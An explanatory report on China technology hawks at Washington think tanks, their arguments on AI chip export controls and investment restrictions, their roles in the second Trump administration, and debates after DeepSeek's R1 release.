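# China technology hawks at conservative Washington think tanks and in the second Trump administration

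## The analysts and what they argued before 2025

A China hawk is someone who treats China's government as an adversary and favors restricting its access to American technology, capital and markets. Many hawks who specialize in technology work at four right-of-center research institutes in Washington: the Heritage Foundation, the Hudson Institute, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). They want the United States to deny China advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially the chips it runs on. Some people from this circle entered the government after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. There they encountered chip-sales advocates, meaning officials, executives and analysts who believe that selling some AI chips to China serves American interests.

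### The four institutes

A think tank pays researchers to influence policy. They write papers and newspaper columns, testify before Congress and brief the staff who draft bills, and private donors cover most of the cost. Think tanks also hire officials whose party has lost an election, and the next administration recruits from them. Dustin Carmack, a typical case, began at the Heritage Foundation, became chief of staff to two Republican congressmen and then to Trump's director of national intelligence, and was back at Heritage by April 2021 (Heritage Foundation, 2021). David Feith served in the State Department in Trump's first term and later on the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and security policy, before the Hudson Institute hired him.

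AEI, the oldest of the four, takes no institutional positions. Its fellows speak for themselves and print a notice saying so on their congressional testimony. Heritage expects its staff to take one agreed position in public, and it writes governing plans for Republican presidents. Hudson grew out of Cold War defense planning and hires many former officials. FDD was founded around the time of the September 11, 2001, attacks and became known for its work on terrorism and sanctions against Iran before it argued for using the same financial tools against China.

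### How chips became the main object of policy

AEI fellow Klon Kitchen (2023) testified to a House subcommittee in *AI Is a National Security Lifeline* that advantage in AI comes from algorithms, data and hardware. Hardware is the easiest of these for a government to block from export, because the best AI chips come from a few firms that depend on American technology. Researchers publish algorithms, and China has plenty of its own data.

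The instrument is export control, meaning rules that forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or require a government license to sell them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Congress's audit office gives advanced chips and radars as examples (GAO 2025). BIS can require a license to ship any product with certain technical specifications to a given country. It can also put a foreign organization on its Entity List, after which sellers need a license to supply that organization with controlled goods. The foreign direct product rule extends BIS's authority to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. This matters a great deal for chips because Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones.

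According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS mostly targeted individual firms in Trump's first term, above all the telecommunications company Huawei. The Biden administration moved to controls on whole technologies. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could no longer sell its A100 and H100 there. It cut the speed at which the chips exchange data with one another from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to these versions by measuring a chip's total processing performance and its performance density (performance relative to chip size). Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down H100 with strong memory, well suited to running trained models.

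Washington also persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to align their own controls on chipmaking equipment, and in 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need. Chinese firms could still get computing power through other countries. On January 15, 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits. The United States and 18 partner countries needed no licenses. Most other countries could buy through approved data centers, with a cap on the total compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) that each company could install in each country. The rule set a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. It also covered the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed American models. The Trump administration later rescinded the rule.

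### Kitchen, from Heritage to AEI

Kitchen came to technology from counterterrorism. He had been the Defense Intelligence Agency's lead analyst on al Qaeda's senior leadership and had worked on cyber strategy at the National Counterterrorism Center, according to George Mason University's *Klon Kitchen*. He then advised Ben Sasse, a Republican senator from Nebraska, on national security, and directed Heritage's Center for Technology Policy before joining AEI.

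At AEI he and Bill Drexel, a research assistant who had studied Chinese state surveillance, wrote "Pull US AI Research Out of China", listed in Defense One's *Author Archive*. They accepted that international scientific collaboration is generally good, but argued that in this case it aided a despotic power's oppression at home and belligerence abroad. A chip ban does nothing to stop collaboration from helping China in this way, because researchers carry the knowledge with them.

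By July 2023 Kitchen was more hopeful about the AI race. He told the subcommittee that a year earlier he would have given the United States the lead in algorithms and China the lead in data, and called hardware a "jump ball", because American firms designed the best chips but factories deep in China's sphere of influence made them. Large language models had changed his mind. He now believed that America dominated the underlying science and that limits on the sale of graphics processors (the chips that train AI) were constraining China. He wanted limits on Chinese cloud services next. He also hoped that censorship would spoil the data used to train Chinese models. The Chinese company DeepSeek would test that hope in January 2025.

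The "lifeline" in his title was economic. Kitchen thought the United States was spending too little on its military and that growth from AI could pay for more. He relied on a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy. That estimate includes China, so it doesn't show that the United States would gain relative to China. In the same testimony he warned of automated cyberattacks and cheap disinformation and, in the longer term, of systems whose decisions nobody can explain and weapons that choose their own targets. He treated both the promise and the danger of AI as reasons to stay ahead. George Mason University lists a Wall Street Journal piece from that November that quotes him, "AI Is a National-Security Danger", and a July 2024 AEI article under his name, "The US Must Secure Its Supremacy Against China in AI and Cloud Computing".

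Heritage had meanwhile rebuilt the technology center he left. Lora Ries took over as director in early 2021, and Carmack and Kara Frederick joined as research fellows that April. Frederick had spent six years as a counterterrorism analyst at the Defense Department and had led counterterrorism programs at Facebook. She later became the center's director and then went into government. When Heritage announced the two hires, it said they would work on the threats of both "Big Tech censorship" and China's cyber aggression. Kitchen, by contrast, treated American technology companies mainly as an asset in his testimony two years later.

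### American money in Chinese technology

Export controls restrict goods and know-how but not capital. Derek Scissors, an economist at AEI and previously at Heritage, had worked on capital flows for years. He runs the China Global Investment Tracker, a public database of large Chinese investments and construction projects abroad. He told O'Brien (2022), in *Derek Scissors on the Case for Partial Decoupling*, that by 2022 Chinese investment in the United States, excluding bonds, had fallen from its 2016 record to one or two billion dollars a year. Beijing had clamped down on money leaving China, and Washington had strengthened CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. American investment in China faced almost no restrictions. Scissors asked why the United States would stop Chinese firms from buying a technology in America but let Americans pay to develop the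 same technology in China.

Scissors (2024) gave figures for American investment in China in *Funding Your Opponent's Technology Is Not Competing*, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Direct investment in mainland China, meaning new assets or large stakes in existing ones, stood at $126 billion at the end of 2022. Holdings of Chinese stocks and bonds, Hong Kong included, were much larger, at $516 billion in 2016, $1.4 trillion in 2020 and $910 billion in 2022. Much of this money passes through the Cayman Islands and similar places, so the Treasury's monthly figures miss it. Nobody in the government knew which industries the money went to. Scissors asked for annual figures by sector and for a law banning all American investment in three to six critical sectors. Failing that, Congress could ban investment in any activity for which the government had recently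 refused an export license or blocked a foreign purchase.

He wanted the ban to apply to sectors because he thought company blacklists could not work in China, since the state moves assets from listed firms to unlisted ones. He thought the Entity List was a poor tool there for the same reason. The Congressional Research Service gives a supporting example. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium and reportedly transferred some of its research teams to it. BIS never listed Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers.

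The usual objection to a ban on American investment in China is the cost. Scissors answered that Shanghai's stock index was lower in April 2024 than in January 2010, while America's S&P 500 had risen from 1,100 to 5,000, so a ban would probably have made investors richer. Even if a ban had kept out half the new money of 2017 to 2020 and cost investors three percentage points of return, he put the loss at not much more than $3 billion a year. That looks too low. Half of the rise from $516 billion to $1.4 trillion is about $440 billion, and three percent of that is about $13 billion a year; his figure fits a single year's inflow. But even $13 billion is small for the American economy, so his conclusion still holds. Another objection is that investors learn what Chinese laboratories are doing. Scissors called this absurd, since private companies don't invest for that purpose and would not tell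 the government what they found unless it forced them to.

FDD's China program made the same case that year. Its chairman, Matt Pottinger, had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Its other leading names included Craig Singleton, who had written on Chinese ties to American universities, and Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, who had studied "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of turning civilian innovations to military use. Pottinger (2024) drew on all three in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He argued that China has no truly private companies, because the Communist Party keeps cells inside firms and a 2017 law obliges every organization to assist state intelligence. An American investor therefore can't know that a commercial partner will stay commercial. He also argued that naming the dangerous firms one by one had failed. The Treasury's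 blacklist held 68 companies, with none added since December 2021.

His examples vary in strength. 4Paradigm, an AI company with money from Goldman Sachs and Sequoia Capital China, reportedly sold the Chinese military software for battalion command decisions. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing made the list partly because its academics co-authored three AI papers with a Chinese military university in 2018. The papers show contact between the laboratory and the university but give little evidence of what the military gained.

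Scissors and Pottinger agreed that the rules should cover sectors and include stocks and bonds, and that the Treasury had shown no interest in doing this. They disagreed about how many sectors to cover. Biden's draft rules covered chips, AI and quantum computing. Pottinger wanted Congress to consider adding biotechnology, robotics, advanced manufacturing and green energy, and to unwind existing investments, including Microsoft's laboratory. Scissors thought a long list would delay everything. Elaine Dezenski of FDD urged Congress to define the tool itself, for the Biden administration and later ones (Dezenski 2024). Scissors also preferred a statute, because the next president can void an executive order or decline to enforce it.

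In 2022 Scissors told O'Brien that Americans would regret not pursuing partial decoupling, a deliberate reduction of trade, investment and technology ties with China. He would move three or four critical supply chains out of China, not thirty, and he did not count low-end chips among them. He did not object to another $150 billion a year of American investment in Chinese consumer goods. He thought it would be foolish for Washington to start a complete decoupling, though one might come anyway if China attacked Taiwan.

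### Sobolik's plan against the Belt and Road

Michael Sobolik's work before 2025 had little to do with chips. He worked for Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and then became a fellow at the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington institute smaller than Hudson, according to the Hudson Institute's *Michael Sobolik*. He later moved to Hudson and became one of the louder opponents of chip sales to China. In January 2024 he argued for action against TikTok in National Review's *How America Can Still Cripple TikTok* (2024). His book *Countering China's Great Game*, published the same year, is about the Belt and Road Initiative, the program of Chinese-financed ports, railways and telecommunications that roughly 150 countries have joined.

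In *All Roads Leading to Beijing?*, his testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Sobolik (2024) argued that the Belt and Road uses loans and construction to seek political dominance. Three of its six land routes cross Xinjiang, where Beijing represses the Uyghurs, and he proposed making that repression grounds for financial sanctions. His precedent was the US campaign after 2001 that cut terrorist financiers off from the dollar by threatening the banks that served them. Washington would designate regions of gross human rights abuse and bar American banks from serving anyone who profits from commerce there. Sobolik thought this could cut half of the Belt and Road in Eurasia out of the dollar system. He also wanted American hackers to attack the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, so that the Party's programmers would have to spend their time repairing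 it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Review of "Countering China's Great Game"* found Sobolik's indictment of Beijing convincing but his remedy dangerous. It warned that China might retaliate by ending cooperation on fentanyl, climate and the spread of AI, or by putting more military pressure on America's allies. If Washington had already used all its coercive measures, it would have little left with which to respond. Sobolik had anticipated this objection. He argued that democracies have no obligation to make allowances for the Party's "pathologies", and his whole plan depends on his prediction that the Party would turn inward under pressure.

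### Project 2025 and the quarrels among hawks

Heritage published its own program, "Mandate for Leadership", in April 2023. It is the policy book of Project 2025, a plan by Heritage and allied groups for the next conservative president. The first "Mandate" came out around Ronald Reagan's inauguration in 1981, according to The Conversation's *Project 2025 the policy substance behind Trump's showmanship reveals a radical plan*. Each chapter of the 2023 book has its own author, and the authors do not all agree.

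In the foreword, Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, called for an end to economic engagement with China, which goes much further than Scissors would. Carmack's chapter on the intelligence agencies urged them to modernize to meet the threat from China, a theme Lucas (2023) emphasized in *Next President Must Prioritize Competing With China in Reforming Intel Agencies*. Thomas Gilman, a Commerce official in Trump's first term, covered export controls in chapter 21. He would narrow the exemption that lets universities share basic research without a license, according to the American Institute of Physics. He would also use the Entity List to stop WeChat and TikTok from operating in the United States, according to an online summary, *Chapter 21. Department of Commerce*. Two contributors to the chapter, James Rockas and Robert Burkett, later took senior posts at BIS (JD Supra, *A Roadmap for Export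 Controls?*). The book was harsher still on student visas. Ken Cuccinelli, writing on homeland security, and Peter Navarro, writing on trade, would both cut or end visas for Chinese students.

Muenster (2024), in *Project 2025*, found the book vague on AI, with no proposals on matters such as privacy and safety. The book was published in 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, when a conservative could be a thorough China hawk without having an AI policy.

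They disagreed most openly about trade. The book's trade chapter has two halves, one by Navarro in favor of tariffs and one by Kent Lassman, head of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, against them. Scissors thought tariffs were beside the point, and in his interview with O'Brien he called the first term's China policy "a fraud". Trump had imposed tariffs to shrink the trade deficit with China, but the deficit grew and American holdings of Chinese securities soared.

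His position on industrial policy was less simple. In 2022 he said that borrowing money for programs at home was not competing with China. Two years later he complained that American investment in Chinese chip plants was undermining Washington's subsidies for chip plants at home, which implies that the subsidies had at least some value. He also distrusted the Commerce Department, which runs export controls, because he thought it put the business of American exporters ahead of the national interest. Gilman also wanted tighter controls but started from the opposite idea of the department's purpose. His chapter, *Department of Commerce*, opened by describing its intended role as the voice of business in the president's cabinet.

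The other disagreement was over large technology companies. "Mandate for Leadership" accused them of colluding with the government against American values and called for sweeping antitrust enforcement, for reasons Muenster judged more social and political than economic. Kitchen wanted these companies to be strong. In 2023 he attacked the European Union's AI Act and data rules for holding American firms back, and he counted on the firms' growth to pay for the military. Yet he had also called for American AI research to leave China, and some of that research belonged to companies he was defending in Europe.

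## Who took posts in the second Trump administration, and what became of them

At least five people who had worked at Heritage or Hudson took posts in the second Trump administration. They went to the White House, the State Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but none went to BIS, which writes the export rules for chips. Other China hawks came from Congress or Trump's first administration. Two of these, David Feith and Landon Heid, came closest to shaping export controls, but neither stayed long.

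The table lists the five alumni of the institutes first, then four hawks from elsewhere. "In post" means that, according to a source, the person held the job on that date. Some may have moved since.

| Name | Came from | Government post | China or technology? | Outcome or latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kara Frederick | Heritage, May 2021 to January 2025, finally as head of its technology center | Senior policy adviser to the White House deputy chief of staff | Title names neither | Appointed January 2025 |
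| Jake Denton | Heritage technology researcher | Chief technology officer, FTC | Technology | Appointed February 2025 |
| Michael Needham | Heritage and its political arm, more than a decade, to 2018; later American Compass | State Department counselor | China, within a general brief | Deputy national security adviser from May 2026 |
| Alex Wong | Hudson senior fellow, February 2021 to December 2024; also a Coupang executive | Principal deputy national security adviser | Both, within a general brief | Out by July 2025; now at Hanwha |
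| Jonathan Ward | Hudson senior fellow | Senior adviser, State Department policy planning | China | In post May 2025 |
| David Feith | State Department, first Trump term | NSC senior director for technology | Both | Fired April 2025; now at Hudson |
| Landon Heid | House China committee staff | NSC staff; nominee to run export administration at Commerce | Both | Trump withdrew the nomination in September 2025 |
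| Ivan Kanapathy | NSC staff, first Trump term | NSC senior director for Asia | China | In post May 2025 |
| John Noh | House China committee staff | Deputy assistant secretary of defense for East Asia | China | In post May 2025 |

### From Heritage and Hudson

Frederick went straight from Heritage to the White House, apart from some paid work for the Trump-Vance transition team, according to the financial disclosure in ProPublica's *Kara Frederick*. As an adviser, she couldn't issue licenses or rules, so any influence she had on chip policy would have come through the people she advised.

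Denton had been a researcher in her program. Jody Godoy of Reuters reported his move to the FTC in February 2025, about four years after he finished college. In October 2024, he and Frederick wrote that authoritarian governments would set the rules for AI if free countries did not, and urged Washington to do more in international standard-setting. But the FTC enforces U.S. competition and consumer law, and when Denton arrived it was suing Meta and Amazon and examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. His job had more to do with Heritage's disputes with Big Tech than with its concerns about China.

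Needham rose furthest of the five. He ran Heritage Action, the foundation's political arm, before he joined Marco Rubio's circle in 2018 and became his Senate chief of staff, according to the Latin Times. He later chaired American Compass, another conservative institute, and followed Rubio to the State Department. The Wire China (2025) describes him as a harsh critic of China who called TikTok an "addictive propaganda and espionage app". He took over the department's policy planning staff in September 2025 and became a deputy national security adviser the following May. He had left Heritage about eight years earlier, and his long service to Rubio probably explains the promotion better than his think tank work.

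Wong's tie to Hudson was also looser than his title suggests. *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Wong, 2025) lists a senior fellowship at Hudson with no income and, from July 2021, a salaried job as head of public affairs at Coupang, a Seattle-based online retailer that does most of its business in South Korea. He had also sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission until December 2023 and worked on North Korea in Trump's first term.

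In its first days, the new White House sidelined dozens of career NSC officials while it reviewed their loyalty, but Wong thrived, according to Jewish Insider's *Deputy National Security Advisor Alex Wong wins accolades across the GOP divide* (2025). His boss, national security adviser Mike Waltz, lost his job that spring, and Rubio took it on while still running the State Department. By July, Robert Gabriel and Andrew Baker held the deputy posts (Institute for Global Affairs, *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?* (2025)). In September, Wong joined Hanwha, a South Korean maker of weapons and ships, as chief strategy officer (Marine Link, *Hanwha Appoints Former U.S. Deputy National Security Advisor to C-Suite* (2025)).

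Ward had written *The Decisive Decade*, a book on how the United States can outcompete China economically, diplomatically, militarily and ideologically, and had run a firm that consulted on Chinese political risk. Of the five, he had the post that best matched his think tank work. Policy planning staff write strategy for the secretary of state and do not run programs or grant licenses.

### David Feith and the firings of April 2025

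Feith had the White House job most directly concerned with AI chips, and he did not come from any of the four institutes. He edited opinion pieces for the Wall Street Journal in New York from 2010 and wrote its editorials from Hong Kong between 2013 and 2017, according to Hudson Institute's *David Feith*. In Trump's first term he joined the State Department's policy planning staff and then became deputy assistant secretary for East Asia, where he helped create the administration's Indo-Pacific strategy. In early 2025 he became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, a post he held for less than three months.

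On April 2, 2025, Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, urged Trump at an Oval Office meeting to remove NSC staff she considered disloyal. Vice President JD Vance, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Waltz also attended. By the next day, the White House personnel office had fired at least three senior officials, including Feith, as Lee, Madhani and Miller (2025) reported in *Trump fires NSC officials day after far-right activist Laura Loomer raises concerns*. Trump played down Loomer's role but acknowledged that she had recommended people for jobs. Loomer appeared to take credit for the firings.

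It is unclear why Feith in particular was fired. Loomer believed that Waltz had hired too many "neocons", her word for the party's traditional foreign policy hawks, which would make the firings ideological. A source gave a different account in Jewish Insider's *Top NSC staffers forced out after Trump meeting with Laura Loomer*, saying that Waltz had angered Wiles and the head of the personnel office by trying to bypass the office's vetting of his staff. After he then mistakenly added a journalist to a Signal chat about strikes in Yemen, he was too weak to protect anyone. The source also said that Loomer had compiled instances of the officials' alleged past opposition to Trump. One of those fired, Maggie Dougherty, had worked for Nikki Haley, who ran against Trump in 2024.

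Neither account mentions chips. Feith's dismissal seems unlikely to have been an early win for chip-sales advocates, because the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China that same month and did not reverse the decision until July. But the dismissal did remove an official who would probably have argued against the reversal.

By October 2025 David Feith was a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, working on AI and export controls. *Hudson Welcomes David Feith, Michael Solon, and Nathan Simington to Research Staff* also announced the arrival of Simington, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission.

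### Hawks from Congress and the first term

Heid worked on China at the State Department and the embassy in Beijing, and later set technology policy for the House Select Committee on China. In February 2025 Trump nominated him as assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, the official who helps design controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. Karen Freifeld of Reuters described him as the force behind a series of committee actions against China, including a push to restrict business with Chinese biotechnology firms. The committee had backed global licensing of AI chips just before Biden's Commerce Department issued its AI Diffusion Rule.

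The Senate Banking Committee approved Heid 13–11 along party lines on May 6 (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls* (2025)). His nomination stayed on the Senate calendar until Trump withdrew it in September. Heid was working at the NSC by then. Chris McGuire, who had left the State Department that summer, wrote on X that he feared the administration planned to weaken the controls further. The White House did not answer Freifeld's request for comment, so McGuire's reading remains a guess, though the administration had already reopened H20 sales.

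Kanapathy and Noh had broader jobs. Kanapathy, a former military officer, had handled China and Taiwan at the NSC in the first term. He also wrote two chapters of *The Boiling Moat*, Matt Pottinger's book on defending Taiwan, which linked him to FDD. Noh, a former federal prosecutor, had been deputy general counsel for the Republican majority on the same House committee as Heid. At the Pentagon he worked on policy toward China, Taiwan and the rest of East Asia.

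### Who decided on chips

BIS, an agency of about 500 people, gets its authority mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications alongside Commerce, but BIS issues the licenses.

Contributors to Project 2025 ran BIS during its first weeks under Trump. James Rockas was acting undersecretary for most of February 2025. He had directed a conservative advocacy group, the American Center for Law & Justice Action, and people familiar with his work said he had little background in export controls. He began a review that put many new license applications on hold, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). A former senior official complained to senators that Rockas was personally deciding applications on which the departments had already agreed, in breach of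 the 2018 law. Robert Burkett, the agency's chief of staff and another Project 2025 contributor, replaced him in late February, and BIS resumed processing some licenses. Rockas stayed on as deputy undersecretary until April, when he moved to the State Department.

Jeffrey Kessler then took charge as undersecretary. He is a trade lawyer who enforced tariff laws against unfairly priced and subsidized imports in Trump's first term. He promised the Senate "muscular enforcement" of export controls. His superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had spent his career on Wall Street, where his firm helped take several Chinese companies public. The Wire China classed Lutnick among the administration's pro-business executives and Rubio among its establishment hawks.

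Meanwhile, at least three senior career officials had left BIS or planned to leave by early March 2025, including Matt Borman, who had led the drafting of the 2022 controls on Russia. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, found that waits for licenses were the longest in more than 30 years and that additions to the Entity List had fallen sharply. As lawyers for exporters, they also saw a chance for companies to argue for simpler rules.

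One large exception to the slowdown came in September 2025, when BIS extended its restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by parties on its restricted lists. This partly answered Derek Scissors's complaint about company blacklists. The rule covered tens of thousands of additional companies. BIS suspended it a month later, after trade talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, which showed that the president could trade away a control when he wanted a deal, whatever the law says about Commerce.

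That gave power to anyone the president listened to. In December 2024 Trump named David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor and fundraiser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, saying he would "guide policy" in both (Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024)). The post gave Sacks no power to grant licenses. He left it in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers, Reuters reported. That October Trump gave the title of AI czar to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and asked him to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and religious groups, among others (NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026)).

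The NSC normally settles disputes between departments. Under Rubio, most of its staff had no part in important decisions, according to Geo News' *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (2026). The report suggested the council might recover some influence as Rubio's allies, including Needham, took over its senior posts. Baker's coming departure, reported in *White House national security official Andy Baker to depart administration* (Slattery, 2026), would remove another deputy who was not from Rubio's circle.

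There was some sign of a recovery by November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access, which means renting chips in data centers abroad so that no chip crosses the Chinese border. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC, an acknowledgment that agencies rarely make about their own rules. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce for delay in another chip case. Commerce kept its legal authority, since it still had to issue the rule, but on this occasion others decided how to use that authority. The release does not say what part Needham played.

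### The removals of January 2026

BIS also has an office that investigates foreign technology entering the United States. Under Biden, it effectively barred Chinese passenger cars because their software and data connections could be used for spying. In January 2026 the administration pushed out the office's executive director, Elizabeth Cannon. She resigned, but would otherwise have been reassigned, according to *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say* (Freifeld and Shepardson, 2026). The department had put one of her deputies on administrative leave shortly before (Capitol Releases).

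The administration planned to replace Cannon with a political appointee, and BIS said the changes would strengthen the office. But Commerce had just dropped a plan to restrict Chinese drones, issued no rule on Chinese trucks, and put other actions against China on hold during a trade truce. Justin Sherman (2026), in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*, called the office "gutted". Democratic senators Mark Warner and Elizabeth Warren wrote to Lutnick to protest, and Representative Debbie Dingell asked him for the basis of the removals.

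Cannon's office handled imports and had no say over chip exports, so her removal is better evidence of how much the administration wanted calm with Beijing than of its views on Nvidia.

### Did the hawks staff the administration?

Most of the 1,573 appointees in ProPublica's *Trump Team Financials* have nothing to do with China, so the tiny fraction made up by the five alumni in the table is not a fair test of the claim. The database's front page lists common search terms, which include Heritage, Hudson and American Compass but not FDD or AEI. Their absence from the list doesn't show that those two institutes sent nobody.

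The jobs that control chips are a fairer test. Lutnick and Kessler came from finance and law. Rockas had contributed to a Heritage book but had worked elsewhere, and he ran BIS for only a few weeks. Heid never got the export administration post. Among White House officials, Sacks was an investor, Clayton was a former prosecutor and securities regulator, and Feith had left by early April 2025.

The claim is more accurate for foreign policy in general. Rubio, a longtime hawk, ran both the State Department and the NSC. Needham worked with him at one and then the other, and Ward had joined the policy planning staff. These officials could argue about chips inside the government, but they needed Commerce or the president to act.

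## DeepSeek, the AI race and rules for AI at home

On January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a publicly downloadable model that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 was broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). By January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. According to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed, and Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value that day. Nvidia recovered most of the loss within weeks.

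Much of the damage came from DeepSeek's report in December that it had trained V3, the model on which it built R1, for about $5.6 million. DeepSeek based this figure on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and counted only the last, successful training run. For R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips running for about 198 hours on a preliminary version and about 80 hours on the final one, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. At the same rent, this comes to about $295,000, which covers only teaching an existing model to reason. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers alone.

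### Had the controls failed?

Some analysts concluded that they had. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to do more with less computing power. In *AI's Emerging Paradox* (2025), AEI's Rinehart thought R1 challenged the assumption that advanced AI needs computing resources only rich Western companies can afford. Others argued that the controls had come late and left gaps that Washington should close. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) took this view, as did CSIS and most of the China hawks at the four institutes.

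In *Deepseek's AI Breakthroughs Don't Change the Fundamentals*, Kitchen (2025) wrote that hardware was still decisive and that software efficiency could not replace it. He compared DeepSeek's cost claims to pricing a fighter jet by its last bolt. But he warned that Beijing was getting all the performance it could from its chips, and that DeepSeek might have used distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities.

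Heritage was more dismissive. Burack and Rohlman (2025), in *President Trump Is Protecting America's Technological Edge Over China*, called the idea that DeepSeek had matched American firms for a fraction of the money a false media narrative that had quickly "unraveled". They saw the release as an attempt to intimidate Trump and compared it to Huawei's launch of a phone with a Chinese-made chip during the commerce secretary's visit in 2023. FDD's *'AI's Sputnik Moment'* (2025), by research analyst Jack Burnham, also called the timing a calculated move. Neither text offers evidence for this beyond the date. Hudson's Duesterberg asked in *Is Chinese AI All It's Cracked up to Be?* whether DeepSeek was a "Beijing-coordinated deepfake". It was not, as American university researchers had already reproduced some of its results, and CSIS points out that DeepSeek's paper stated clearly what the $5.6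 million left out.

Some hawks also defended the controls with reasoning that makes it hard to see what would count as failure. Kitchen took DeepSeek's workarounds as proof that the restrictions were working. Burack and Rohlman saw that proof in Chinese anger, and took DeepSeek's success as a sign that stricter controls were needed. Workarounds and complaints do show that the controls hindered Chinese firms, but not by how much.

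The institutes asked for different things:

- At AEI, Kitchen wanted strict enforcement, a crackdown on smuggling, and more investment in computing infrastructure, chip plants and talent.
- At Hudson, Turkel, in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, wanted the foreign direct product rule to cover every AI chip made with American tools or software. He also proposed rewards for whistleblowers, criminal liability for American firms that help evade the rules, inspections after delivery, and limits on American investment in Chinese AI.
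- FDD wanted the administration to finalize Biden's AI Diffusion Rule and expand the energy supply, and Congress to regulate investment in Chinese technology.
- Heritage wanted tighter chip controls and action against smugglers and, from June, a replacement for the Diffusion Rule.

They disagreed most over that rule. Turkel, then a senior fellow at Hudson, shared its aim but thought it would backfire. Its 18 favored partners did not include Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, all NATO allies, and he feared that countries left out would buy from Huawei. But Huawei could not yet make enough good chips for China itself, as Heritage's Smith and Burack noted that October in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (2025), so the danger was smaller than it sounds.

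FDD tried to improve the rule with six recommendations in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a public comment to BIS dated May 15. One would extend cybersecurity standards from data centers to the contractors and communications systems around them. The other five would give countries priority for chips if they screened foreign investment, matched American export controls, protected university research, supported American foreign policy and kept their AI markets open. A country could earn better access by changing its laws, which partly meets Turkel's objection. But the administration abandoned the rule that month. Smith and Burack (2025) agreed in June, in *Trump Must Protect American AI From China*, that the rule had needed substantial reworking, but they called a replacement urgent because Trump had just announced large chip sales to Gulf states with ties to Chinese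 firms.

### The chips DeepSeek used

At least for R1, the chip records fit the view that export controls were late better than the view that they were leaky. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls, and Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023. According to CSIS, the officials who wrote the 2022 rule expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip within the limits, leaving Chinese buyers with a model from 2017 in the meantime. But Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts. It made the A800 simply by blowing some of these fuses on finished A100s, and the H800 needed only minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood its mistake by December 2022, yet it took another ten months to correct it. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion over the roughly one year that the gap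 stayed open, though not all of that was for AI chips.

Sources disagree on whether DeepSeek also had smuggled chips by then. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, reported that it had 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 H100s, which were never legal in China. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the ban, while Nvidia said it had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. A Chinese account in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the View from China* lists only the A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s. DeepSeek had an obvious reason to hide any H100s. But even if it owned other chips, it probably did train V3 and R1 on H800s, because many of its techniques reduce communication between chips, where the H800 is weaker.

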